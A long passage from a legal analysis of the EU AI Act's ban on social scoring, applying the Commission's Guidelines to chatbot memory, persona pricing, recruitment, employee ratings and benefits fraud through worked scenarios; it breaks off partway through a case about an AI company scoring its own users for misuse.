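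The Commission's reading is harder to justify for a deployer. The applicant whom the hiring company rated "low trust" had already taken another job. On the Commission's reading, the company may still have broken the ban, because the rating was capable of leading to rejection. The Article's wording requires the score to lead to worse treatment, and this one did not. Lawmakers wrote "reasonably likely to cause" into points (a) and (b) but left it out of point (c), which favours the company. The Commission's reading would mostly help authorities in cases where a rejection did follow but the recruiter kept no notes.

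### When the chatbot itself treats somebody worse

Sometimes the system that scores a person also decides how to treat them, with no human involved. A chatbot may profile its own user and then give that user shorter answers, worse advice or more refusals. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* shows that ChatGPT already saves psychological information about its users in its memories. In Lerman and Dover's simulations, loan recommendations also depended on gender and religion, although the models were judging invented applicants, not their own users.

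A refusal that other users would not have received is unfavourable treatment in the Commission's sense, even if it causes no harm. It is harder to show that a score caused the refusal.

Sometimes a score clearly leads to worse treatment. Suppose an online shop's support chatbot saves the note "difficult customer, probably dishonest" after several conversations, and later refuses a refund that it grants to others. The note is a label based on the customer's behaviour, and the shop can test its effect by deleting the note and submitting the same refund request again. A chatbot that estimates that a user is "probably under 18" and then blocks certain topics also treats the user less favourably because of a label. This is presumably lawful, but only because protecting children justifies it.

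In other cases there is no note. For example, a user makes many spelling mistakes, and the model gives a simpler and less accurate explanation than it would give a fluent writer. The Commission describes a system that "assigns" scores to people, and a pattern inside the model that no one has read or labelled is not a result assigned to anybody, even if the pattern classifies the user as poorly educated. The Commission's list of the forms a score can take is open-ended, so one could argue that such a pattern counts. But the same argument would cover a chatbot that answers in French because the user wrote in French, and nobody would call that social scoring.

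Researchers can measure differences in treatment by sending a chatbot the same question many times and changing only the information it receives about the user. If the answers get worse when the user appears to have left school early, that trait caused the worse treatment. The test does not show that the system turned the trait into a score, and the ban does not apply without a score.

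## When is the treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion?

A bank can usually refuse a loan lawfully because of a low credit score, even though it is treating the applicant worse because of a score. The ban's last condition separates such cases from social scoring. It has two alternative tests, one about where the data came from and one about whether the treatment is justified and proportionate.

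A good reason for the treatment is no defence under the unrelated-context test. The 2021 proposal contained the same two tests in nearly the same words. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis of the proposal, read them as covering treatment in an unrelated context even where it was justifiable and proportionate. Parliament and Council kept this structure. So the company that turned away an applicant over forum posts could not defend itself under this test by arguing that one lost interview is minor. It would have to show that the forum and the hiring process are related contexts.

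### What makes a context unrelated

Read literally, the Article requires a comparison of two settings, the one the data came from and the one in which somebody treats the person worse. The European Commission mostly compares the data with the purpose of the evaluation instead. It looks for data that have no "apparent connection" to that purpose, or whose use leads to generalised surveillance. Three of its examples of banned practices show where it draws the line:

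| Who scores people, and why | Relevant data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| A tax authority, to choose returns for inspection | Income, property, cars, family members | Social habits, internet connections |
| A welfare agency, to estimate fraud in household allowances | Lawfully collected data that matter for the allowance | A spouse's nationality, behaviour on social platforms, performance at work |
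| A labour agency, to decide who gets employment support | Age, education | Marital status, chronic illness, addiction |

The tax authority and the labour agency also used plenty of relevant data, but their scoring still fell under the ban. A company therefore cannot avoid the ban by combining data from an unrelated source with relevant data such as a CV and references. For the unrelated context to count, though, the unrelated data must have contributed to the worse treatment.

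The examples also suggest that a statistical link is not enough to make a context related. Addiction and chronic illness surely affect somebody's chances of finding work, but the Commission still counts them as unrelated. Genicot describes lenders who, under the slogan "all data is credit data", consider what time somebody applies for a loan online or what they do on social networks. If any correlation made a context related, hardly any company would use data from an unrelated context, because companies have little reason to use data that predict nothing.

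Explaining what makes a context related is harder. The Commission allows authorities to use data from refugee camps, such as whether somebody complied with the rules, for decisions about resettlement or employment. It calls these data relevant, provided the authorities follow migration law. But whether somebody obeyed camp rules seems no more relevant to whether they would be a good employee than their performance at work is to whether they claim benefits honestly. The Commission's examples do not follow from one principle, which limits how far a court can rely on them.

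### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a clearer principle. It holds that every social setting has norms for sharing information, and that sharing is appropriate if it respects the norms of the setting the information came from. Applying the theory means identifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms of sharing. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about an addiction in confidence to get treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms change, which violates the norms of medicine even if the employer would find the information useful.

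This theory explains the labour agency example better than relevance does. People who disclose an addiction or an illness rarely do so on terms that let an AI system use it to decide whether they deserve support. The theory also explains why publicly available information is not automatically fair to use. Anyone could read the applicant's forum messages, but the applicant wrote them as part of a conversation with other members.

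The theory and the ban differ in two ways, however. Under the theory, a receptionist who reads a patient's file out of curiosity violates the clinic's norms even though the information never leaves the clinic, but the unrelated-context test would not cover a score that stayed within one setting. The theory also accepts some movement of information between settings, as when a school checks a teacher's criminal record. The Commission can reach the same result because it gives weight to laws that specify which data are relevant to an evaluation.

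The Commission says that unrelated uses of data violate people's reasonable expectations in most cases, and these expectations resemble Nissenbaum's norms. The hiring company might answer that everybody now expects recruiters to look online. It could also cite the "privacy paradox". *The prohibition of Artificial Intelligence systems that evaluate and classify people*, a chapter by the Spanish constitutional law professor Presno Linera (2025), describes this as people claiming to value privacy while doing little to protect it. But if reasonable expectations followed common practice, companies could make any use of data lawful by doing it often enough, so "reasonable" has to refer to what people are entitled to expect. An applicant who posted under a pseudonym has an especially good argument, since the pseudonym shows that they wanted to keep the forum separate from the rest of their life.

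### Scores used for another purpose

A score can carry data from one context to another. Genicot reports that credit scores in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were meant for banks, but that landlords, employers and car insurers soon began using them. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this the "off-label" use of scores. Canadian critics have compared credit scoring to a parallel justice system that hears only the creditor's side.

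Genicot argues that an EU employer who chose staff by their credit scores could break the ban, and Presno Linera says the same of a credit rating that affects a promotion. Both readings follow easily from the text, because the data comes from borrowing and the worse treatment happens at work. The same would hold if a recruiter pasted an applicant's credit report into a chatbot and asked for a reliability rating.

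Presno Linera sees no such problem when an organisation uses data in the context they came from. An employer could score its workers using data from the employment relationship, and an electricity company could set different prices using customers' supply data. On this view, the test rules out moving data between contexts, not scoring itself.

### Training text, prompts and memory

The data about the applicant in a traditional credit score are fairly easy to list. A general-purpose model's judgement can draw on three bodies of data: the text its developer trained it on, much of it from the web; material in the prompt or that the system looks up; and notes from earlier conversations. The Article refers only to "the data", which the Commission describes as data about the scored people's behaviour or characteristics that the AI system uses to score them. So data count only if they are about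 the person and the system uses them for this evaluation.

Training text usually meets neither requirement. The model learned from it which ways of writing people tend to call impulsive, but the text is mostly about other people. SCHUFA's software similarly relied on what had happened with earlier borrowers, but it scored the woman who applied for the loan on her own data.

The opposite reading would also make the test meaningless for language models. They are trained on text from the whole web, including recipes, court reports and fan fiction, and no decision has a context related to all of that. A bank that gave a model only an applicant's income and debts would still meet the unrelated-context test whenever it refused a loan because of the model's rating. That would ban credit scoring that uses financial data, which the Commission expressly accepts.

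The best argument for counting training text is that the Article's wording is "the data", not "the person's data". Genicot also refers to data "used to build a scoring system" when discussing whether contexts are related. But Genicot's examples there, such as the hour of the application, are facts about the applicant, so the passage gives little support for counting text about other people.

The exception is when a recruiter types in only a name and the model answers from memory, because the training text is then the source of data about that person. This could happen with a politician, or with an applicant whose blog was in the training data. The context of the blog then matters, but the company probably cannot find out where the model's answer came from, or whether the model made it up. The Commission expects companies to show which sources a system used, so asking a model to assess someone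 from a name alone is riskier than supplying a document.

The prompt is the clearest case. The forum messages are about the applicant, and the model uses them to produce the rating. The word "originally" in the Article refers to the messages' first setting, the forum, so the company could not successfully argue that it collected them itself, for recruitment, by copying them into the chatbot. A CV, however, comes from the context of looking for work, and so, arguably, does a LinkedIn profile, since people write those partly for employers.

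The company might also argue that the label "impulsive" was new information that the model generated during recruitment. The Commission rules this out in the labour agency example, where it also objects to variables that the agency inferred from unrelated contexts. An inference should therefore count as coming from the same context as its source data. Otherwise a company could turn any unrelated data into related data by having a model summarise them first.

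The same applies to material that the system finds on its own. Suppose a recruiter pastes in only a CV, and the chatbot searches the web and finds a local newspaper report about the applicant's dispute with a neighbour. The recruiter did not choose that source, but point (c) does not require the user to know which data the system used. A company could avoid the problem by turning off web search, or could at least keep a list of the pages the chatbot opened.

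Another test could be whether data from an unrelated source changed the outcome. Suppose a company interviews everyone who scores at least 5 out of 10. A model rates an applicant 7 based on the CV and references, but 4 when a newspaper report is added. The applicant then misses the interview because of the report. If the rating had fallen only to 6, the unrelated data would have changed the score but not the outcome.

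A chatbot's stored memory can mix contexts without anybody intending it. For example, a recruiter might complain to a chatbot about a neighbour's loud parties, and the neighbour might later apply for a job the recruiter is filling. If the chatbot uses its note about the parties to assess the application, it judges a job applicant on data from private life. Using notes about a colleague's lateness to assess their work would be different, because those notes came from work.

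The hardest case involves what employees tell a chatbot. Suppose staff ask the company's chatbot how to cope with burnout, and a manager later asks the same chatbot who could handle a promotion. Presno Linera's view might allow this, because the data came from within the employment relationship. But an employee who asks for help is not submitting to an assessment, and the Commission treats a jobseeker's health data as unrelated even to a decision about employment support. A court should probably treat asking for help and being considered for promotion as different contexts, even though both happen at work and in the same software.

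The Future of Privacy Forum considers the ban relevant to AI personalisation, and this is most obvious with memory. Many of ChatGPT's notes on its users are psychological. If a note reads only "panics under pressure", nobody may be able to tell whether it came from a conversation about work, a driving test or a divorce. A company that used the note to score somebody could then hardly prove that it came from a related context.

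### Aim, gravity and severity

The disproportion test can apply even if all the data came from the right place. The European Commission gives no formula for it, but its explanation amounts to four steps:

1. **Aim.** Identify what the treatment is for. If it has no legitimate aim, it is unjustified.
2. **Gravity.** Assess how serious the person's social behaviour was.
3. **Severity.** Assess how badly the treatment affects the person and their fundamental rights.
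4. **Comparison.** Decide whether the severity is out of proportion to the gravity, given the aim.

For the last step, the Commission refers to the EU's general principle of proportionality, under which a measure must suit its aim and go no further than necessary. It also mentions ethics, fairness and social justice, but these give a company very little idea of what to expect.

One of its examples is a municipality that uses AI to score residents' trustworthiness. The city counts late library books, rubbish left on the street on the wrong day, late payment of local taxes and too little volunteering. It blacklists residents with low scores, withdraws their benefits and watches them more closely. Getting people to return books and pay taxes is a legitimate aim, so the city passes the first step. But returning a book late is trivial and failing to volunteer isn't wrong, while losing benefits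 can leave someone without money for rent. The library could get its books back by charging a late fee or suspending borrowing.

In another of the Commission's examples, a public agency scores families to find children at risk and in some cases takes children away after minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines. The Commission includes this among the banned practices, so even an aim as important as protecting children does not justify a response this far out of proportion.

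Scoring people's conduct to change it is not necessarily disproportionate. Presno Linera defends points-based driving licences, which are meant to change drivers' behaviour. Genicot notes that these licences penalise only breaches of traffic rules, while a scoring project in the Chinese city of Changsha also rewarded giving blood. The offence, the penalty and the aim of a points-based licence all concern road safety, and drivers in Spain can recover their points.

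The delivery company Glovo's scoring of its couriers shows how the test might work within a single context. According to a 2020 judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, which Presno Linera quotes, Glovo gave couriers up to 5 points and deducted 0.3 each time they were unavailable, without good reason, in a slot they had booked. Couriers with the best scores got preferential access to orders. The judges were deciding whether couriers were employees, not whether the scoring was lawful. If such a system used AI, it would probably not meet the unrelated-context test, since both the data and the treatment concern deliveries. Under the disproportion test, a small deduction that couriers can contest looks defensible, but permanently excluding a courier for one missed slot does not.

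### Whether a rejection can be disproportionate

Not getting an interview is different from losing benefits, because employers don't owe anybody an interview. If 1,000 people apply and a company interviews ten, it turns down 990 people who did nothing wrong. The company could argue that it is selecting applicants rather than punishing them, so the gravity of anybody's behaviour is irrelevant.

Genicot expects AI developers to make a similar argument, that scoring only identifies attributes that help predict something. A bank would add that its model is statistically valid and that each variable is one among many. The argument is serious, but it makes the justification depend on how well the prediction works. A chatbot's rating of character from social media posts is barely better than chance, so it does little to help a company hire good staff and can hardly justify rejecting anybody. Accuracy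 therefore matters to whether the treatment is justified, although it doesn't affect whether a score led to worse treatment.

Presno Linera gives two examples of disproportionate treatment at work: political, religious or cultural opinions on a social network generally keep somebody from getting a job, or customers' ratings of a worker's friendliness are enough for dismissal. Comments that insult the employer are different, because Spanish law allows them to affect an existing employment relationship. Under this approach, what an applicant wrote matters more than what the model infers about their character. Threats against former colleagues might justify rejecting an applicant, but a rude joke about a football team should not.

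Chatbots make it difficult to compare the treatment with the person's conduct, because they often reduce many minor incidents to one serious-sounding trait. For example, a chatbot might label someone "hostile" after thirty irritable messages, and a company might then reject the person because of that label. Under the disproportion test, the company should compare the rejection with the messages themselves.

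### Scores built on personality alone

A score can rest on personality characteristics alone, but the disproportion test compares treatment only with people's "social behaviour or its gravity". Genicot argues that people can be responsible for their behaviour, but not for their age or the result of an intelligence test, and that only behaviour can be more or less grave. Genicot suspects that the drafters were thinking of the Chinese system, which aimed to make citizens more virtuous.

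This leaves a gap for scores that use no behaviour. Suppose the hiring company gives a model only applicants' ages, home addresses and scores on a personality questionnaire, and rejects everybody the model labels "low resilience". There are three ways to apply the test:

- **It does not apply.** There is no behaviour to compare the rejection with, so only the unrelated-context test remains. This follows the words closely, but it gives people less protection against bad treatment for things they cannot change than for things they did.
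- **It is always met.** Without any behaviour, the gravity is zero, and any worse treatment is out of proportion. This would ban ordinary credit scoring, because lenders refuse people with low incomes who have done nothing wrong.
- **Only the word "unjustified" applies.** The company needs no grave behaviour to point to, but it does need a legitimate aim and a good reason for using these characteristics.

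The third reading is the most sensible. "Unjustified to their social behaviour" is barely grammatical, which suggests that "unjustified" stands on its own. Recital 31 counts against this, since it uses the phrase "disproportionate or unjustified to the gravity of their social behaviour". But the Commission explains "unjustified" as, for instance, lacking a legitimate aim, which doesn't depend on how grave the behaviour is. In one of its examples, a public authority uses internet connections, family status and education to look for fraud in student housing grants. The Commission considers both tests met because these indicators seem neither relevant nor justified, although family status and education are not behaviour.

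The puzzle matters less for most uses of chatbots, because a model usually infers personality from something the person wrote, said or did. When it infers from a forum member's messages that they are "impulsive", the messages are the behaviour, and the company can compare their gravity with the rejection. The puzzle matters mainly when the input is test results or demographic facts.

Genicot also points out that the two tests overlap, because using data unrelated to the purpose can be unjustified. In the Commission's child benefits example, which meets both tests, a tax authority uses low income, dual nationality and social behaviour to place parents in categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". It then stops their benefits, demands repayment and denies them the usual arrangements for paying off debt.

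### Evaluation that stays lawful

According to Recital 31, the ban should not affect lawful evaluation of people "for a specific purpose in accordance with Union and national law". Taken literally, this adds almost nothing, because a practice that breaks the ban is not lawful. The European Commission interprets it to mean that an evaluation stays outside the ban if it has a specific purpose, the data come from a related context, and any worse treatment is justified and proportionate. Compliance with a law that specifies the relevant data and ensures fair treatment can help to show that these conditions are met.

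Each of the Commission's examples of lawful scoring comes with limits:

| Lawful practice | Data | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Income, expenses, other financial circumstances | Must comply with consumer protection law |
| Fraud detection by companies | Transactions, related metadata, past history | Consequences must be proportionate to the fraud |
| Car insurance with a tracking device | Speeding and other unsafe driving | The higher premium must match the risk |
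| Safety checks on online platforms | Data relevant to the platform and the purpose | Penalties must fit the misbehaviour |
| Targeted advertising | Users' preferences | No exploitative or unfair price differences |

Small changes can turn a practice on this list into a banned one. The Commission objects to a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan. It also objects to an insurer that uses customers' spending data, obtained from a bank, to set life insurance premiums. A driver's speed is more closely connected to the risk of an accident than their credit rating is. Presno Linera cites a 2015 Consumer Reports investigation which found that car insurers in the United States gave credit ratings more weight than driving records.

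EU law largely settles which data are relevant to a loan. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use information about a consumer's finances and forbids them to obtain it from social networks. A lender that pasted an applicant's social media posts into a chatbot would therefore find it very hard to argue that the contexts were related. The Commission names no comparable law for hiring, although it accepts "specific employee evaluations" as a legitimate practice, so recruiters have much less guidance on which data are relevant.

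Police have the most freedom to score people. The Commission places scoring by law enforcement outside the ban even if it combines data on social behaviour from several contexts, as long as the data are relevant to preventing or prosecuting crimes and the treatment is proportionate. In such cases, the relevance of the data can replace the Article's comparison between the context of the treatment and the context the data came from. A separate ban limits AI predictions that somebody will commit a crime.

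### Whether a narrow task is a specific purpose

If a recruiter asks the hiring company's general-purpose chatbot one question about one applicant for one job, does that count as evaluation for a specific purpose?

On a restrictive reading of the ban, a company that evaluates people lawfully with a general-purpose product keeps the protection for lawful evaluation, because the recital refers to the purpose of the evaluation practice, not of the tool. If a company cannot escape the ban by using such a product, it should not lose the protection by using one either. The Act's structure also supports this reading. Lawmakers listed AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, which makes them legal if they meet strict requirements, and they would hardly have regulated a practice they had already banned. Presno Linera expects scoring tools that use data from the context of the decision to count as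 high-risk, not prohibited. The Commission adds that compliance with the high-risk requirements may help a company avoid the ban.

Employers, landlords and universities have to choose between people somehow, and a recruiter's private hunch may be no fairer than a score. If the ban covered every questionable rating, they might return to hunches that nobody can inspect.

Genicot makes the best argument for the broad reading, that the Article contains no exception for specific purposes. A score with one narrow purpose can still lead to disproportionate treatment or rest on data only loosely connected to that purpose. Since a recital cannot add an exception to an article, the sentence in Recital 31 on specific purposes protects only evaluations that lead to treatment that is neither in an unrelated context nor out of proportion. The high-risk list does not change this, because the Commission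 accepts that using a high-risk system can be prohibited in specific cases. CAIDP Europe, which wants a ban without loopholes, would presumably agree, since almost any organisation can name a specific purpose for its scoring.

The purpose may also be less specific than it looks. Whether an applicant seems trustworthy is a broader question than whether they can operate a forklift, even if the recruiter asks it about only one vacancy. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* treats trustworthiness as a combination of good intentions, care, keeping promises and competence. Judging all of these comes close to the general assessment of "moral personality" that worried the Commission's expert group in 2019.

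The broad reading is more convincing, because it follows the Article, while the restrictive one depends on a recital. Using a general-purpose tool should neither count against the company nor excuse it. A narrow purpose can still help the company by making worse treatment easier to justify, but it also reduces the data that have an apparent connection to the decision. For example, a company hiring a forklift operator can have a model check licences, work history and safety training. If the company insists that this is all it wants to know, it will be harder to explain why it also gave the model two years of forum messages.

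## Which common uses would be caught?

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the same rating can be lawful in one setting and banned in another, so each use needs its own assessment. Of the seven uses of general-purpose AI below, the first two build on documented practices and the other five are invented.

No court or authority has ruled on any of these uses. Each result comes from applying the text of Article 5(1)(c) and the Guidelines to the facts given, and a court could decide differently. "Caught" means that the use seems to meet every condition. "Probably caught" means that one condition leaves some room for argument, "doubtful" that a court could find the decisive condition either met or not met, and "outside" that the use fails at least one condition.

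Every case meets some of the conditions. An organisation uses an AI system to evaluate people from months or years of data about what they did or what the system inferred about them. The remaining questions are whether the system produces a score, whether the score leads to worse treatment, and whether that treatment fails the unrelated-context test or the disproportion test.

| Use | Decisive question | Likely result (text and Guidelines applied, not a ruling) | One changed fact | Likely result after the change |
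|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A chatbot remembers its user and adapts its tone | Does the user fare worse? | Outside | A life insurer sets premiums by the chatbot's profile | Caught |
| 2. A shop sets prices by personas inferred from chats | Is the higher price unjustified? | Doubtful | The chats come from another company's parenting app | Probably caught |
| 3. A platform suspends users by trust score and sells the score to a letting agent | Is renting a flat related to selling online? | Caught because of the sale; the suspensions alone are outside | The platform keeps the score to itself | Outside |
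| 4. A recruiter has a chatbot rate applicants from social media | Are the posts related to the job? | Probably caught | The chatbot reads former employers' references instead | Outside |
| 5. An employer rates staff from their work messages | Does the rating justify the loss of a bonus? | Doubtful | The assistant also reads personal email | Probably caught |
| 6. A benefits office asks which claimants seem dishonest | Do social media posts have a connection to the claim? | Caught | The assistant reads only income declarations and payroll records | Outside |
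| 7. An AI company scores its users for misuse | Do the measures fit what the user did? | Outside | The company reports a user who threatened nobody | Probably caught |

### 1. A chatbot that remembers its user

ChatGPT has saved notes about its users for some time, and in June 2026 OpenAI introduced a more capable version of this memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes memory as a way for ChatGPT to learn a user's preferences, projects and constraints, so that later conversations need not start from scratch. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new version writes a continuous profile in prose, sorts it into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, and updates it in the background. Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, adds that the profile includes things the user never typed and that users cannot see all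 of it.

The older version already saved personal information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* studied 80 users, most of them in Europe, and found health information in the memories of 35 percent of them. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT should not save such information unless asked. One example from the paper is a note that the user fears failure, particularly about major career decisions.

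Suppose a user in the EU has a note about their fear of failure in their profile, and ChatGPT answers more gently than usual when they ask for help with a job application. This use has some features the ban covers, since a fear of failure is a personality characteristic and ChatGPT may have inferred it from years of conversations. Whether a note in prose counts as a score is open to argument. Either way, the use is outside the ban under its text and the Guidelines, because a gentler answer is not worse treatment.

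The answer would be less certain if the note also led ChatGPT not to mention a serious weakness in the application, because the user would then get worse advice than someone without the note. Such cases are difficult to prove because a kind tone and bad advice can be hard to tell apart.

Now suppose the provider gives a life insurer access to the profiles, and the insurer charges more to users whom the chatbot labels "anxious". The ban would cover this use. The label is a score, the higher premium is worse treatment, and the user revealed the anxiety while asking for help with a job application. Conversations with a chatbot are at least as remote from life insurance as the customers' bank data in the European Commission's insurance example, even if the insurer argues that anxiety matters to health.

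### 2. A shop that sets prices by persona

Companies in the United States already use personal data to set prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, uses the term "surveillance pricing" for companies' use of detailed information about consumers to target prices or offers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*). Researchers and businesses have not agreed on a single definition of the term.

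*FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing* (Broderick, 2026) lists location, browsing history and purchase history among the data that companies use for personalised pricing. The Week's *Retail* (2026) adds demographic data. In Aslam, Rose and Levitt's *How personal data is being used to control what customers see* (2026), the head of an economic think tank discusses how companies also use such data to change which products customers see. It is harder to say how much of this work AI does today, since a consumer protection expert in CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* describes personalised prices set by AI as something retailers want.

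Unlike these American companies, the shop in this example also uses customers' chats. It sells furniture online in the EU and has an assistant built on a general-purpose model. Over eight months, a customer asks the assistant about cots and mentions that a baby is due, that there is no time to compare shops, and that money is no problem this year. The model assigns the customer the persona "hurried, not price-sensitive". Based on this persona, the shop's software charges the customer €276 for a cot that others can buy for €240.

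The persona is a label, so it counts as a score. It led directly to the higher price, which the shop could confirm by deleting the persona and reloading the page. Paying €36 more is a financial harm. The unrelated-context test probably does not help the customer, because the chats and the price both concerned buying a cot.

The remaining question is whether the price difference is disproportionate. Exploitative price differences can fall within the ban, but the European Commission does not explain when a difference becomes exploitative. Shops have long charged some customers more than others, for instance by giving discounts to students. A 15 percent markup on a cot that the customer could buy elsewhere may not be serious enough to be disproportionate. Based on the text and the Guidelines, it is doubtful whether the ban covers this markup, and slightly more likely that it does not.

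The best argument on the other side compares this case with practices the Commission accepts. When a company charges speeding drivers higher premiums, or gives faster returns to customers who send little back, it can point to something the person did that makes the difference fair. The hurried customer has only talked to the shop, and is charged more only because a model predicted they would pay it. A court could easily call that unjustified. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has taken a similar view of some prices in a statement on unfair differential pricing, and the Commission notes that such practices could fall under the AI Act when AI makes them possible.

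This argument is strong, but it would apply very widely. Since better treatment for some implies worse treatment for others, a shop that gives a discount to everyone labelled "bargain hunter" would also have to justify charging everyone else full price. To avoid this, a court might consider how large the difference is and how badly people need the product. The ban would then apply much more clearly to a price difference on medicine for a sick child than to one on a cot. If the persona only decided which cot appeared first on the page, the use would resemble ordinary advertising and stay outside the ban.

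Suppose instead that the chats come from a parenting app run by another company, where the customer asked for advice about sleepless nights. The shop buys the persona and charges the same €276. The customer pays more because of a conversation that had nothing to do with buying furniture, and the shop can no longer argue that it learned everything as a seller. The ban probably covers this version, though the shop could argue that advice for new parents and products for new parents belong to the same context.

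### 3. A trust score that leaves the platform

A marketplace for used goods has a language model read users' messages, disputes and cancelled sales. The model gives each user a trust score from 0 to 100 and updates it monthly. The marketplace suspends accounts that score below 20. It also sells the scores to a letting agent, who turns away applicants who score below 50.

The suspensions meet most of the conditions, since people lose their accounts because of a number based on months of behaviour. But the behaviour and the penalty both occur on the marketplace, so the suspensions are banned only if they are too harsh for the misbehaviour. Suspension would be too harsh for a seller who answered a buyer rudely, but not for one who took money from six buyers and sent nothing. If the marketplace suspends only people who cheat, the suspensions are outside the ban.

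The sale to the letting agent changes the result. On the text and the Guidelines, the ban covers the agent's use of the score, even though the agent did not produce it. The unrelated-context test decides the case, because prospective tenants lose a flat over how they sold bicycles and old phones. The agent might say that somebody who cheats buyers will also cheat a landlord, but a statistical link is not enough to make two contexts related. The agent's cut-off of 50 also excludes people whom the marketplace trusts enough to keep.

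The marketplace is in the weaker position of the two businesses because it sold the scores to a letting agent and can hardly claim it did not foresee how the agent would use them. If the agent pasted the list into a chatbot and asked it to rank the applicants, the agent would also be a deployer, responsible for that use.

If the marketplace kept the score to itself, the ban would not cover any part of this use, even though the model and its accuracy would be the same.

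The ban may matter more for housing than for other areas, because the Act's high-risk duties may not cover it. In a 2025 consultation, respondents told the European Commission that the high-risk list does not clearly include AI for screening tenants. A letting agent who rated people only on their past rent payments would probably avoid the ban, and might avoid the high-risk duties too.

### 4. A recruiter who asks about reliability

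A company's recruiter pastes two years of an applicant's social media posts into a chatbot and asks for a reliability rating from 1 to 10. The company interviews only people who score 6 or more, and this applicant scores 4.

The rating is a number, the cut-off makes it hard to deny that the rating led to the rejection, and losing an interview is a harm. Whether the ban applies again depends on the unrelated-context test. The closest official statement is the European Commission's example of a government that rates all citizens on their social interactions, purchases, online activities and punctuality in paying bills. In it, the Commission mentions job opportunities influenced by social media activity as treatment in an unrelated context.

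The company could object that this example describes a state that watches every part of people's lives, while its recruiter looked at one person's posts for one job. That difference is real, but it concerns the size of the system. Posts written for friends are no more closely connected to a job when only one company reads them. The disproportion test also supports applying the ban, since a rating barely better than chance is a weak reason to reject anybody.

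Based on the text and the Guidelines, the ban probably covers this use, but the answer depends partly on the job and the posts. Somebody who applies to manage a company's social media accounts can expect the company to look at their public accounts, and a court might treat their posts as work samples. A court that interprets the bans narrowly might also decide that one rating by one employer is too minor to be covered.

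Meeting the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment tools could help the company's case, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Until then, an employer who wants to make this argument has to follow the duties voluntarily.

Suppose the recruiter instead gives the chatbot references from former employers that cover the same two years and mention repeated unexplained absences. The chatbot again answers 4, and the applicant again loses the interview. This use is outside the ban because the data come from work, the absences are a good reason to doubt somebody's reliability at work, and the recruiter can check them with a phone call.

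### 5. An employer that reads its staff's messages

A company with 300 employees uses an AI assistant that can read all work email and team chats. Management asks it to rate each employee's commitment from 1 to 10, based on the past year's messages. The 30 people with the lowest ratings lose their €2,000 annual bonus.

The employees receive scores that cost them money. It is less clear than in the recruiter's case that the unrelated-context test is met, because the employees wrote the messages at work and the bonus is also part of their work.

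People also mention personal matters in work messages, such as a parent's illness or a move after a separation. In its labour agency example, the Commission treated facts like these as unrelated data. If the model rated somebody's commitment lower because of such remarks, the company used unrelated data, and it probably cannot find out whether that happened.

The disproportion test depends on whether the rating can justify the lost bonus. Rewarding good work is a legitimate aim, but a measure has to suit its aim. The studies on personality suggest that a model's assessment of someone's character is weak evidence. A year of work messages may be more informative, because they also contain missed deadlines and unanswered questions. The lost bonus would look justified if the company could show that low ratings went to people whose work had been poor, but not if it had only the rating itself.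 The result is doubtful under the text and the Guidelines.

The best argument for leaving this use outside the ban is that managers have always withheld bonuses based on vague impressions, mostly legally. Lawmakers also put AI that evaluates employees on the high-risk list instead of banning it. If a poor rating method were enough to break the ban, every bad appraisal written with AI's help would be subject to the Act's heaviest fines, and the high-risk duties on accuracy would be largely redundant. A judge who took seriously the Commission's call to interpret the ban narrowly might well accept this argument.

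But being on the high-risk list does not mean that any rating can justify any consequence. The company is therefore in a much better position if a manager checks each low rating against the person's actual work before deciding on the bonus, and the company drops any ratings the work does not support.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act does not deal adequately with agents that move between personal and professional settings. Suppose some employees have linked their personal email accounts to the company's assistant so that it can manage their calendars, and it also reads those messages when it rates their commitment. An email to a fertility clinic, or to a friend about changing careers, could now cost an employee €2,000. The ban probably covers this case under the unrelated-context test. The employees agreed to the link only for calendar management, and the ban has no exception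 for consent anyway.

### 6. A benefits office that asks who seems dishonest

An official at a benefits office has a general-purpose assistant that can read the files of 2,000 claimants and search the web. The official asks which claimants seem dishonest. The assistant reads the claim forms and letters, finds some of the claimants' public social media posts, and names 40 people. Inspectors visit only those 40.

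Listing people as seemingly dishonest labels each of them. Inspecting them is unfavourable treatment even if the inspectors find nothing. The decisive condition is that the treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, and this use is very close to the European Commission's example of a welfare agency that used behaviour on social platforms to look for fraud. This use is caught under the text of the ban and the Guidelines.

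The office's defences are weak. A legitimate aim does not help under the unrelated-context test, and it does not matter that the official never asked the assistant to look at social media. Inspectors make the final decision about each claim, but the assistant had already selected the people they would visit.

Governments have done similar things with purpose-built systems. Polish labour offices used one to sort unemployed people into profiles. Poland dropped it after it was found unconstitutional, according to a Commission footnote. The Dutch tax administration recorded signs of possible fraud from its own files, other public bodies and third parties in a system called FSV. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. Neither case involved the AI Act or a chatbot. These administrations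 had to build a system first, and somebody could have objected while they were building it, whereas the official in the example only needs to write a one-sentence prompt.

Suppose the assistant can read only the income claimants declared and the payroll records the office lawfully collects to calculate payments. It names 40 people who declared less than they earned, and inspectors visit them. This version is outside the ban because the data are relevant to the benefit and the inspections follow from something the claimants did.

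### 7. An AI company that scores its own users

The company behind a chatbot runs a second model over its users' conversations and keeps a misuse score between 0 and 1 for each account. Users who score above 0.7 lose access to some features. If a user scores above 0.9, an employee reads the conversations and can close the account, or alert the police if the user seems to be planning violence.

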